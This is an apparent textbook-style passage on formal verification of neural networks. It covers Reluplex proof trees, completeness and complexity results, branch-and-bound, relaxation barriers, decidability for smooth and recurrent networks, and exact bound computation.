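### The running example as a proof tree

The running example is to decide whether y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) can exceed x + 1/4 for some x in [−1, 1]. Splitting once on the sign of x determines which ReLU is active. If x ≥ 0, the first is active and the second is inactive, so their outputs are p = x and n = 0. If x ≤ 0, the outputs are p = 0 and n = −x. As before, we can replace > with ≥ because the slack of 1/4 rules out ties.

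For x ≥ 0, the certificate multiplies each of these constraints by 1:

- y − x ≥ 1/4 (the negated property)
- p − n − y = 0 (the output)
- x − p = 0 (the first ReLU)
- n = 0 (the second ReLU)

On the left everything cancels, and the sum is 0 ≥ 1/4.

For x ≤ 0, the constraints and multipliers are:

- y − x ≥ 1/4, times 1
- p − n − y = 0, times 1
- p = 0, times −1
- n + x = 0, times 1

The sum is again 0 ≥ 1/4, so both leaves are contradictory and the query is UNSAT. The bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 have multiplier 0 in both certificates, so the property holds for every real x.

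If we remove the negated property from both lists and keep the other multipliers, the rest adds up to x − y = 0 in each case. Merging the cases gives y = x, and therefore y ≤ x. So the tree that refuted y ≥ x + 1/4 also contains a proof of the strongest fact about the output. This derivation proves y ≤ x with one split, whereas a series of queries with slacks 1/4, 1/5 and so on could never have proved it.

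More generally, suppose the certificate at a leaf gives the negated property multiplier 1 and ends in 0 ≥ s. The property then holds at that leaf with a margin of at least s, and the smallest s over all leaves is a safe margin for the whole input region. This improves the bound the user asked about but gives no information about other combinations of variables. We obtained y = x because the original question was about y − x.

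### The Reluplex calculus

Reluplex reaches its contradictions indirectly. It looks for a solution and reports UNSAT for a branch when the search there can go no further. Katz and colleagues describe each state of the search by a configuration ⟨B, T, l, u, α, R⟩:

- T, the tableau, is a set of equations, each of which expresses one variable in terms of others.
- B contains the variables on the left-hand sides of these equations, called basic.
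- l and u give every variable a lower and an upper bound, possibly infinite.
- α is the current assignment. It always satisfies the equations, but it may violate bounds and ReLUs.
- R lists the pairs of variables that are the input and output of a ReLU.

Every linear constraint gets a new variable. For example, y = p − n becomes a = y − p + n, with the lower and upper bounds of a both set to 0. All variables start at 0, which satisfies the equations.

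The Update, Pivot and Failure rules come from simplex. Update moves a non-basic variable to a value within its bounds and recalculates the basic variables. If a basic variable is out of bounds, Pivot exchanges it with a non-basic variable that has room to move in the direction that would bring the basic variable back toward its bounds. If no such non-basic variable exists, Failure ends the branch with UNSAT.

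The other rules deal with ReLUs. Two update rules repair a violated ReLU, one by changing its input and the other by changing its output. Another pivot rule prepares for such repairs. ReluSplit divides the problem according to the sign of a ReLU's input. ReluSuccess ends a branch with SAT when the assignment satisfies all bounds and all ReLUs. Two more rules derive tighter bounds from an equation and the bounds of its variables.

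To see the search at work, take the identity network with x in [0, 1] and look for an output in [0.5, 1]. This is the example that Katz and colleagues work through:

1. The output y starts at 0, which is too low, so Update sets it to 0.5. This breaks the output equation, and a pivot followed by an update repairs it by raising p to 0.5.
2. Now the first ReLU has output 0.5 but input 0. An update raises its input to 0.5.
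3. That input has to equal x, so another pivot and update raise x to 0.5.
4. The input of the second ReLU has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

All constraints now hold, and the answer is SAT with x = y = 0.5. The search never had to split.

The Failure rule is Farkas' lemma in another form. It applies when the equation for a basic variable and the bounds of the other variables in it make it impossible for that variable to satisfy its own bounds. The equation is a linear combination of the original equations, and the coefficients are the certificate. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the lemma for this setting and shows that simplex can build the certificate as it runs. In the paper's example, the equation b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ with x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives b₂ ≤ −2, but the current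 branch requires b₂ ≥ 0.

### Soundness and completeness of Reluplex

Because of the splits, a run produces a tree of configurations, which is a refutation if every leaf is UNSAT and a witness if some leaf is SAT. Katz and colleagues claim two results:

- Soundness: a query with a refutation is UNSAT, and a query with a witness is SAT.
- Completeness: every query has a refutation or a witness.

SAT answers are sound because pivoting rewrites the equations without changing their solutions, and bounds only get tighter on the way down the tree. An assignment that passes ReluSuccess at a leaf therefore also solves the original query. Refutations are sound because a satisfiable query can't have one. Any solution to the query satisfies all bounds at the root. Tightening a bound never excludes it, and at a split it belongs to at least one of the two branches, because a ReLU's input is either at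 least 0 or at most 0. Failure can't apply to a configuration whose equations and bounds have a solution, so at least one leaf is not UNSAT.

Splitting on every ReLU and then running simplex at each leaf gives a complete procedure, provided that simplex uses a selection strategy that guarantees termination. Every leaf then ends in SAT or UNSAT. If at least one leaf is SAT, the tree is a witness of satisfiability, and otherwise it is a refutation.

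This argument requires every solution of the linear constraints at a leaf to satisfy the ReLUs as well. The ReluSplit rule printed in the 2017 paper doesn't ensure that, because it changes only the bounds of the ReLU's input. In the running example, it would record x ≥ 0 but not p = x. The assignment x = 0, p = 1, n = 0, y = 1 would then satisfy all the linear constraints in both branches, including y ≥ x + 1/4. Failure could therefore never apply, so the printed rules cannot refute the running example, even though it is UNSAT.

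The proof works once we add an equation for each ReLU. In the version of the split that Isac and colleagues use, the active branch also gets the equation f = b, and the inactive branch gets f = 0. A ReLU whose sign is already clear from its bounds also needs the matching equation, because ReluSplit doesn't apply to it.

The theorem guarantees a refutation or a witness, but not a list of consequences. The calculus has no rule for merging branches, so it cannot conclude a fact at the root from its holding in every branch. The bound-tightening rules do derive consequences, but from the whole query, including the negated property. If the query is SAT, such a bound holds for the counterexamples but may be false for the network's other inputs. If the query is UNSAT, the bound may follow only because an unsatisfiable query implies every statement. Bounds derived below a split also depend on the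 case assumed in that split.

Verifiers also use some rules other than linear combination. For example, a ReLU's input is never greater than its output, so an upper bound of 5 on the output is also an upper bound on the input. Isac and colleagues treat such steps as lemmas with their own justification, because no combination of the tableau's equations yields them. The lemmas make proofs shorter but don't extend what is provable in principle, since a split on the ReLU would give the same bound in both cases.

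### Making the search stop

Splitting on every ReLU at the start guarantees termination, but with n ReLUs it may create 2^n leaves before simplex has made any progress. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that without any splitting, the search can loop forever, because repairing a ReLU pushes some variable out of its bounds and moving it back breaks the ReLU again.

The program usually repairs a ReLU first and splits on it only once the number of repairs passes a fixed threshold. No branch needs to split on the same ReLU twice, so each branch contains finitely many splits and repairs. If the simplex steps between them also use a selection strategy that prevents cycling, every run ends.

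Katz and colleagues set the threshold at 5 after some experimentation. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough, because the tighter bounds then settled the others. A leaf can also become contradictory before every ReLU is settled. Isac and colleagues give a small network with two ReLUs in a row, where the inactive case of the first is already contradictory. Only the active case needs a second split, so the tree has three leaves instead of four.

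A contradiction may also depend on only some of the splits above it. Suppose the search finds a contradiction after eight nested splits, but the contradiction already followed from the first five. The search can then undo the last three at once, without exploring their other branches. Katz and colleagues adopted this technique, called conflict analysis, from SAT solvers.

### Why short refutations are unlikely in general

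A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, in that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also found that the problem stays NP-complete for very simple networks.

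One gap concerned membership in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that a program can guess a counterexample and run the network on it. This works only if some counterexample has a short description, and they gave no reason why a real-valued input should have one. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Solvable linear programs with rational coefficients have solutions of polynomial size, so whenever there is a counterexample, there is a short one. The same argument shows that the ReLUs are the source of the difficulty, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time if their number stays below a fixed limit.

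The other gap was in the proof of hardness, which translates sets of clauses with three literals each into networks. A satisfying assignment has to correspond to a counterexample, so the translation must stop inputs from taking values between "false" (0) and "true" (1). Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x in [0, 1] close to 0 or 1 by requiring that

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

be between 0 and ε. But when ε is at most 1/2, every x in [0, 1] meets this requirement. For small ε, for example, x = 1/2 gives 0.

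Sälzer and Lange found a construction that works with a single hidden layer and a single output. Given m clauses over n atoms, let the inputs x₁, …, xₙ range over [0, 1] and let the output be

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the sum of the literals of clause j, with 1 − x standing for the negation of x. The absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |x − 1/2| = ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x). The query is whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum then subtracts 1 for each clause whose literals are all false. So y = n/2 is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

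This network has just 2n + m ReLUs, and the specification only bounds individual variables. Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for multi-layer networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative). So restricting the architecture or the weights is unlikely to make verification easy in general.

We should therefore expect short proofs for SAT answers but not for UNSAT answers. A counterexample proves a SAT answer, and anyone can check it by running the network. If every UNSAT query also had a proof of polynomial size that a program could check in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Isac and colleagues point out that whether NP equals coNP is a major open question, and that equality may well be impossible. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

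This limit applies to every proof system whose proofs are quick to check. It concerns the worst case, and particular queries can have very short refutations, as the running example does. The size of a case-split tree depends mainly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes.

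### Branch-and-bound

According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), most modern verifiers combine case splits with fast methods for bounding the values in a network. This combination is called branch-and-bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) analysed earlier verifiers as forms of branch-and-bound, and *When to Trust AI* (2023) classes Reluplex as one because it splits on ReLUs and computes bounds with some of the ReLU constraints left out.

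In the running example, the property holds if the margin m = x + 1/4 − y is never negative. For each part of the branch-and-bound search, a bounding method computes a lower bound on m. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the possible outcomes. If the lower bound is above 0, the property holds on that part. If the method finds an input with a negative margin, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the part and tries again.

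The bounds usually come from a relaxation. Suppose a ReLU's input b lies between l < 0 and u > 0, so the ReLU is unstable, meaning that either phase is possible. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard relaxation, which requires the output f to lie on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above the line f = αb for some α between 0 and 1. These constraints are linear, so a lower bound on m follows from them by a linear combination, as in the affine form of Farkas' lemma. Splitting on the ReLU makes it exactly linear in each case, which removes the relaxation error. A finished branch-and-bound tree for a true property is therefore a refutation by linear combination and case splits, like the tree for the running example.

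*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which presents a verifier built on this scheme, states that completeness is guaranteed once all unstable ReLUs have been split. This is right only if the bounds at the fully split leaves take the splits into account.

A method that ignores the split constraints can fail to close an empty leaf. The running example has a leaf where both ReLUs are inactive. If inactive means that a ReLU's input is below 0, this leaf requires x < 0 and −x < 0, so no input belongs to it. Both ReLU outputs are set to 0 there, so y = 0 and m = x + 1/4. A method that uses only −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 computes a lower bound of −3/4 on m. It cannot close the leaf, and there are no ReLUs left to split.

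*Fast and Complete* (2020) solves this problem by running a linear program on such leaves. With every phase fixed, each ReLU's input is a linear function of x, so the program can test exactly whether the phases are compatible. Here x < 0 and −x < 0 add up to the contradiction 0 < 0, so the verifier can discard the leaf.

Leaves that do contain inputs need the split constraints too. If both ReLUs are active, then x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and the margin is 1/4. Without the constraints, the margin formula at this leaf, 1/4 − x, has a minimum over [−1, 1] of −3/4 again. A linear program that includes the split constraints finds the correct minimum. Such programs are slower than bound propagation, which computes bounds layer by layer, and *Beta-CROWN* adds that they cannot be accelerated on graphics processors. It therefore builds the split constraints into bound propagation.

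A verifier needs a separate rule for ties, where the exact minimum of the margin is 0. In the running example, the property y ≤ x has a tie at both leaves. A verifier that accepts a leaf only when the bound is above 0 would never confirm this true property, even with exact bounds.

Some verifiers split the input region instead of the ReLUs. The region can always be split again, so termination depends on how quickly the bounds improve. Suppose a verifier handles the running example with plain intervals, which record only the range of each variable. On an interval of width w that doesn't cross 0, it computes the same range for x and y, so its lower bound on the margin for y ≤ x + 1/4 is 1/4 − w. Sixteen intervals of width 1/8 are therefore enough to prove the property. For y ≤ x, the bound is −w, which is negative however small the intervals are, so the search never ends. A more practical reason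 to split on ReLUs, given in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, is that splitting the input region is inefficient when there are many inputs.

The order of the splits does not affect completeness, but it can greatly change the size of the tree. In an example from *Learning to Split* (2025), splitting on one ReLU of a toy network closes one branch immediately, because the bounds there contradict the constraint on the output. Splitting on another ReLU first only shows that x₁ ≤ x₂ in one branch and x₁ ≥ x₂ in the other, and the verifier still has to split both.

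## Where the completeness theorems stop

Case splits make a ReLU verifier complete, but each one can double the work, so verifiers prove as much as they can without them. The methods that avoid splitting are sound and fast, but they cannot refute some UNSAT queries. Completeness is also harder to obtain, and sometimes impossible, for networks that use smooth activation functions, feed their output back into themselves or accept inputs of unlimited size.

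### Intervals and triangles

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer. In the running example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. The ReLU outputs p and n therefore lie in [0, 1], and y = p − n lies in [−1, 1]. Since y is at most 1 and x is at least −1, this proves y ≤ x + 2, which is far weaker than the property y ≤ x + 1/4. The bound is so loose because interval propagation ignores how p depends on x.

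The triangle relaxation keeps part of that dependence. For a ReLU with output f and an input b between l < 0 and u > 0, it has the same upper line as the standard branch-and-bound relaxation, but uses both extreme lower lines (α = 0 and α = 1) at once:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. In the running example, the constraints are:

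- p ≥ 0, p ≥ x and p ≤ (x + 1)/2
- n ≥ 0, n ≥ −x and n ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding half of each lower bound on n gives n ≥ −x/2, so y = p − n is at most (x + 1)/2 + x/2 = x + 1/2. The constant 1/2 is the smallest possible, because the point x = 0, p = 1/2, n = 0, y = 1/2 satisfies all the constraints. This point is spurious, since the real network returns 0 for x = 0, but it also satisfies the negated property y ≥ x + 1/4. The relaxed query therefore has a solution, and no sound system can derive a contradiction from it.

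The linear reasoning is not at fault here. The relaxed constraints simply entail less than the network's own equations do.

A verifier in this position can split or answer "unknown". *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes incomplete algorithms as typically sound but not guaranteed to answer every instance. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence that the property fails. The triangle relaxation decides neither y ≤ x + 1/4, which is true, nor y ≤ x − 1/4, which every input violates. Most tools would find a counterexample to the second by testing a few inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that an "unknown" earned no points in the 2025 competition, the same as a timeout.

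### The convex barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied a large family of methods that relax each activation function separately. Some of these methods search for the worst point that the relaxed constraints allow, and others for multipliers like those in Farkas' lemma. Under mild conditions, none of them can give a tighter bound than the one obtained from the tightest convex relaxation of each activation, which for a ReLU is the triangle relaxation.

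Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this limit for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each image, the relaxation gives a distance within which no adversarial input exists, and an attack finds an adversarial input at some larger distance. The attack's distance was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the relaxation's. The optimal relaxation did only slightly better than an existing method that needs less computation. Weak attacks could explain part of the gap, but the relaxation also fell well short of exact results where a slower verifier had computed them.

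The limit applies to methods that treat a neuron's input as a single number with a range. Consider the maximum of two numbers in [0, 1], written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which bounds the maximum by 3/2. If we consider x₁ and x₂ separately instead of only their difference, we get ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the correct bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives all such inequalities for a single neuron whose inputs have known ranges. These inequalities do not help in the running example, where each ReLU has only one input and the triangle is already as tight as possible.

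Multi-neuron relaxations, which constrain several ReLUs together, do solve the running example. The true values of p and n always satisfy the linear equation p − n = x, so the equation also holds throughout the convex hull of those values (the smallest convex region that contains them). The relaxation therefore proves y = x without a split. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites an earlier theorem by Maximilian Baader and others that such relaxations, given enough resources, compute exact bounds for every ReLU network with one hidden layer.

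Mao and colleagues prove that this fails for deeper networks, even with the most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time. In their construction, x again ranges over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The convex hull of this path contains (1, 1/2), which the network never reaches. The remaining layers compute

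2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 1/2|

for some positive number T. The smallest value on the true path is T, but the value at (1, 1/2) is 0. So it is true that the output is always at least T/2, and the relaxation cannot prove it. Constraints on later layers can't remove the spurious point, because they have to allow every value that the constraints on earlier layers admit.

We can make the error in this example as large as we like by increasing T, but that also widens the network's true output range. In a further theorem, Mao and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the error can be arbitrarily large even relative to the true range.

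Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem either. If each group of jointly relaxed layers spans a fixed fraction of the network's depth below 100%, the relaxation still fails on some networks. The proof inserts layers that copy their inputs, until no group reaches from one half of the original network to the other. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once would always be exact, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing the tightest one is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues extend the negative result to sigmoid and tanh, and have formalised their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

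Rewriting the network can make the relaxation exact again. If the true outputs range from m to M, then adding the layers

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M)

at the end changes no output. A joint relaxation of the two new ReLUs keeps the result between m and M. This would be circular as a verification method, since it needs the bounds that it is supposed to find. It does prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function has some network that the relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation has no such guarantee, because Baader and others showed that it fails on every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

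Splitting restores completeness too, and a tighter relaxation can then avoid many splits. For one network that computes the maximum of d numbers, Mao and colleagues show that branch-and-bound with single-neuron relaxations produces 2^(d−1) leaves, whereas the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splits. This comparison assumes the verifier must find exact bounds. In practice, a verifier can stop once its bounds are tight enough to prove the property, so the reduction in splits may be smaller.

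### Smooth activation functions

The theorems about case splits cover more than ReLU. Sälzer and Lange prove that the query problem is in NP for feed-forward networks with rational weights and any piecewise-linear activations, when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and tanh have no linear pieces, so some relaxation error remains after any finite number of splits.

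Softmax has the same difficulty. It turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(xᵢ) by their sum. At the end of a classifier, we can ignore softmax if only the label matters, because it doesn't change which score is largest. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use it in their inner layers, where we can't ignore it. With two scores, the first probability is the sigmoid σ(x₁ − x₂), so any complete method for softmax would also have to handle sigmoids.

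Interval propagation with input splitting is still refutation-complete for queries about smooth networks if all the constraints are non-strict and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. If such a query is UNSAT, then every input violates some constraint by at least a fixed amount s > 0, because a continuous function on such a region has a minimum. Interval propagation on small enough pieces will detect a violation of that size, provided that the program can compute eˣ as accurately as it needs to.

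Combining interval bounds with a grid search still doesn't give a decision procedure. If some input satisfies every constraint strictly, testing points on finer and finer grids will eventually find a solution. But if every solution meets some constraint with exact equality, the grids may miss them all, and the intervals will never exclude them, so the procedure may run forever.

Nobody knows whether some other algorithm could decide every query. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide all statements about the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and order. Whether this remains true when we add the exponential function has been an open question since the 1950s. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks with four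 activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

It is easy to show that an algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide verification. We replace each y = σ(x) with the equivalent equation (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and treat the other activations similarly. For the converse, a query has to express multiplication and exponentials by means of activation functions. The key is the logarithm, which for x between 0 and 1 satisfies

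ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A query can express an inverse such as σ⁻¹(x) by constraining a sigmoid neuron's output to equal x and using that neuron's input. It can express products using logarithms, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The rest of the proof relies on a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie that reduces Tarski's problem to formulas that such queries can express.

This converse needs NLReLU, which few networks use. Tanh adds little to sigmoid, since tanh x = 2σ(2x) − 1. With multiplication, we could recover the exponential from sigmoid alone by solving z(1 − σ(x)) = σ(x) for z. In its analysis of training, *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) uses the fact that sigmoid and the exponential can each be defined from the other. But a network with rational weights can only multiply its values by constants, and the proof by Isac and colleagues uses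 NLReLU to form general products. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether verifying networks with only sigmoids is as hard as Tarski's problem, and they name removing NLReLU as future work. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still states the theorem for the same four functions and describes Tarski's problem as unsolved.

*Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the query problem as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations, meaning that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most complexity theorists believe this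 polynomial problem is harder than any problem in NP.

In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with the right answer on every query about a smooth network. Several tools that König classes as complete accept sigmoid and tanh networks, but a completeness proof based on splitting ReLUs doesn't cover those networks. The PyRAT team likewise claims completeness only for ReLU networks. For sigmoid and softmax, the team promises "precise abstractions", which are relaxations.

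### Allowing an error of δ

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed a weaker guarantee that remains achievable with exponentials. A δ-complete procedure takes a query with bounded variables and a rational number δ > 0, and always stops with one of two answers:

- UNSAT, with its usual meaning.
- δ-SAT, which means that the query has a solution once we loosen every constraint by δ, so that t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ.

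Both answers are correct if the original query has no solution but the loosened one does. A δ-complete procedure is therefore refutation-complete only for queries that remain UNSAT after loosening.

In the running example, loosening the equations for p, n and y by δ each lets y exceed x by up to 3δ. The negated property loosens to y ≥ x + 1/4 − δ. Both conditions can hold exactly when 4δ ≥ 1/4, so the procedure must return UNSAT for any δ below 1/16. In a deep network, the weights can magnify a small error in an early layer, which may require a much smaller δ. For the property y ≤ x, where y can equal x, the loosened query has a solution for every δ, so the procedure may return δ-SAT each time even though the property is true.

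An UNSAT answer to a robustness query thus proves that the label never changes in the given neighbourhood. A δ-SAT answer might come from a genuine adversarial input, an input where the wrong label only nearly wins, or an input slightly outside the neighbourhood. Running the network on the input the procedure found may reveal a real violation. If it doesn't, the query is still undecided, and the user can try again with a smaller δ.

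*Verisig* treats sigmoid networks in this way and calls the result "strong evidence" that its approach is promising. That seems fair for networks whose properties hold with some margin, and engineers would usually want that margin too.

Allowing a tolerance also lowers the complexity of verification. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, define a version of the problem in which only the output has a tolerance. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. A "no" therefore proves the property, but a "yes" does not prove a violation. They show that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and many other activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons. This puts verification of smooth networks with a tolerance in the same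 complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks.

### Unlimited steps and unlimited inputs

Some systems apply the same network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. If the number of steps is fixed, we can stack that many copies and verify them as one large network. Bournez and colleagues study what happens when it isn't, and ask whether the state can ever enter a given region. For ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, the answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

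- The problem is NP-complete if the query writes the limit in unary, as a row of strokes.
- It is NEXP-complete if the query writes the limit in binary, because a short numeral can then stand for an enormous number of steps. (NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.)
- It is undecidable if there is no limit.

The proof builds networks that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of zeros and ones, and the network stores each half of the tape as one number, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with different digits, so a ReLU network, which is always continuous, can read the first digit. But a verification query covers a whole box of inputs, and most points in it do not encode a tape. The network's fourth coordinate therefore permanently records when the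 simulation has read an invalid digit, and the query excludes those inputs.

Undecidability here rules out any sound, refutation-complete system whose proofs a program can check. If such a system existed, a program could alternate between looking for a solution with one step, then two, then three and so on, and generating all possible proofs of UNSAT. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide an undecidable problem.

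Verification can also be undecidable when inputs have no size limit. Isac and colleagues mention Sälzer and Lange's proof of this for certain graph neural networks, which take a graph as input. The proof concerns message-passing networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its value from those of its neighbours. For networks that classify whole graphs, it is undecidable whether some graph, of any size, produces an output that meets a given specification. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification is decidable for networks that classify a single node, if there is a fixed limit on the number of neighbours. After k rounds, the output depends only on nodes at most k steps away, and the limit on neighbours also limits how many of those there can be.

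Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange study transformer encoders that read a sequence and accept or reject it. For a class of these encoders with unlimited precision, it is undecidable whether a given encoder accepts at least one sequence. The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width numbers, although some versions are NEXP-hard. These theorems depend on allowing sequences of any length. A robustness query about one particular sentence has a fixed length, so the undecidability result does not apply to it, but if the encoder uses exact softmax, the open problem about exponentials applies.

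### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores its weights and values as integers of a few bits. It has only finitely many inputs, so trying all of them decides any query about its output. We can also treat each bit as an atom and translate the query into clauses, for which resolution is refutation-complete.

There are still far too many cases to check one by one. A 28 by 28 pixel image with 8 bits per pixel has 2^6272 possible values, more than 10^1888. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification uses bit-vector logic, a language for operations on strings of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it is probably much larger than NP.

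Finite precision therefore makes the problem decidable but not easy, and the proven lower bound here is higher than for exact ReLU networks. The bound depends on the form of the query. If every counterexample has a polynomial number of bits and can be checked in polynomial time, the problem is in NP. The PSPACE-hard queries must therefore lack at least one of these properties, unless NP equals PSPACE.

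Networks that run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic have finitely many possible inputs, so verifying them is decidable in principle for any activation function, provided the query describes the rounded computation rather than the exact function over the reals.

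## Algorithms that extract consequences from a network

Even a complete verifier checks only the properties a user gives it, and users often want facts they cannot state in advance. An engineer may need to know how large an output can get, which inputs make a controller turn left, or which pixels of an image determine its label. These are all consequences of the network's equations. A program can find some of them by repeated refutation, choosing each query based on the previous answer. Others are better computed directly or extracted from a refutation.

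### Numerical bounds

Suppose we want the smallest number d for which y ≤ x + d holds throughout the running example. Interval propagation proves y ≤ x + 2, and the input x = 0 gives y = 0, which rules out negative values of d, so the smallest d lies in [0, 2]. Bisection halves this range by testing its midpoint with the query y > x + 1. If the query is UNSAT, the smallest d is at most 1, and if it is SAT, the smallest d is greater than 1.

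For this network, every answer is UNSAT, and after 20 halvings the gap is about 0.000002. Each step proves a consequence of the network, but the search never reaches y ≤ x. A user who guesses d = 0 can confirm it with one query if the verifier handles strict inequalities.

In principle, a program can make that guess itself. If the weights and input bounds are rational, the smallest d is a fraction, and we can compute an upper limit N on its denominator. Two different fractions with denominators up to N are at least 1/N² apart, so a short enough range contains only one candidate, which a last query can confirm. (The range left after 20 halvings contains no fraction with a denominator of 500,000 or less, apart from 0.) Repeated refutation can therefore find exact bounds on ReLU networks, although N can be extremely large for a network of realistic size.

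Exact optimisation returns the number directly. The usual method is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with output f and an input b between l < 0 and u > 0, we add a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and require

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ uz and f ≤ b − l(1 − z).

With z = 1 these constraints give f = b, and with z = 0 they give f = 0. The solver starts by letting z take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation. In the running example, the maximum of y − x under that relaxation is 1/2. The solver then tries z = 0 and z = 1 for the first ReLU, and the maximum is 0 in both cases. Since the input x = 0 attains this value, the solver can stop. It has proved that y ≤ x and that y − x has no upper bound smaller than 0.

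The user still has to choose the expression y − x, and the solver supplies only the constant. Maximising x − y as well gives x ≤ y, and the two results together give y = x. If the solver runs out of time, it can still report the best value it has found and the highest value that any unexplored case might reach. This gives the same guarantee as an unfinished bisection.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used this approach to find the smallest input change that alters a classifier's label. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier one. They were also the first to determine the exact adversarial accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The verifier found an adversarial input for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

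The largest robust radius at an input is the distance up to which the label cannot change. Bisection can find it because a classifier that is robust within some distance is also robust within any smaller one. An UNSAT answer raises the lower end of the search range, a SAT answer lowers the upper end, and a timeout changes neither. Elsaleh and colleagues ran such a search with the Marabou verifier on 1,000 images of digits, for a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, which is small by current standards. The search determined the radius to within 0.001 for 160 images before the time limit, or for 185 when the verifier reused clauses learned from earlier queries.

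With an incomplete verifier, bisection yields only the lower end, because an answer of "unknown" doesn't establish a violation. Salman and colleagues therefore took the upper end from an attack. The optimal relaxation took so much computation that they ran this search on only ten digit images.

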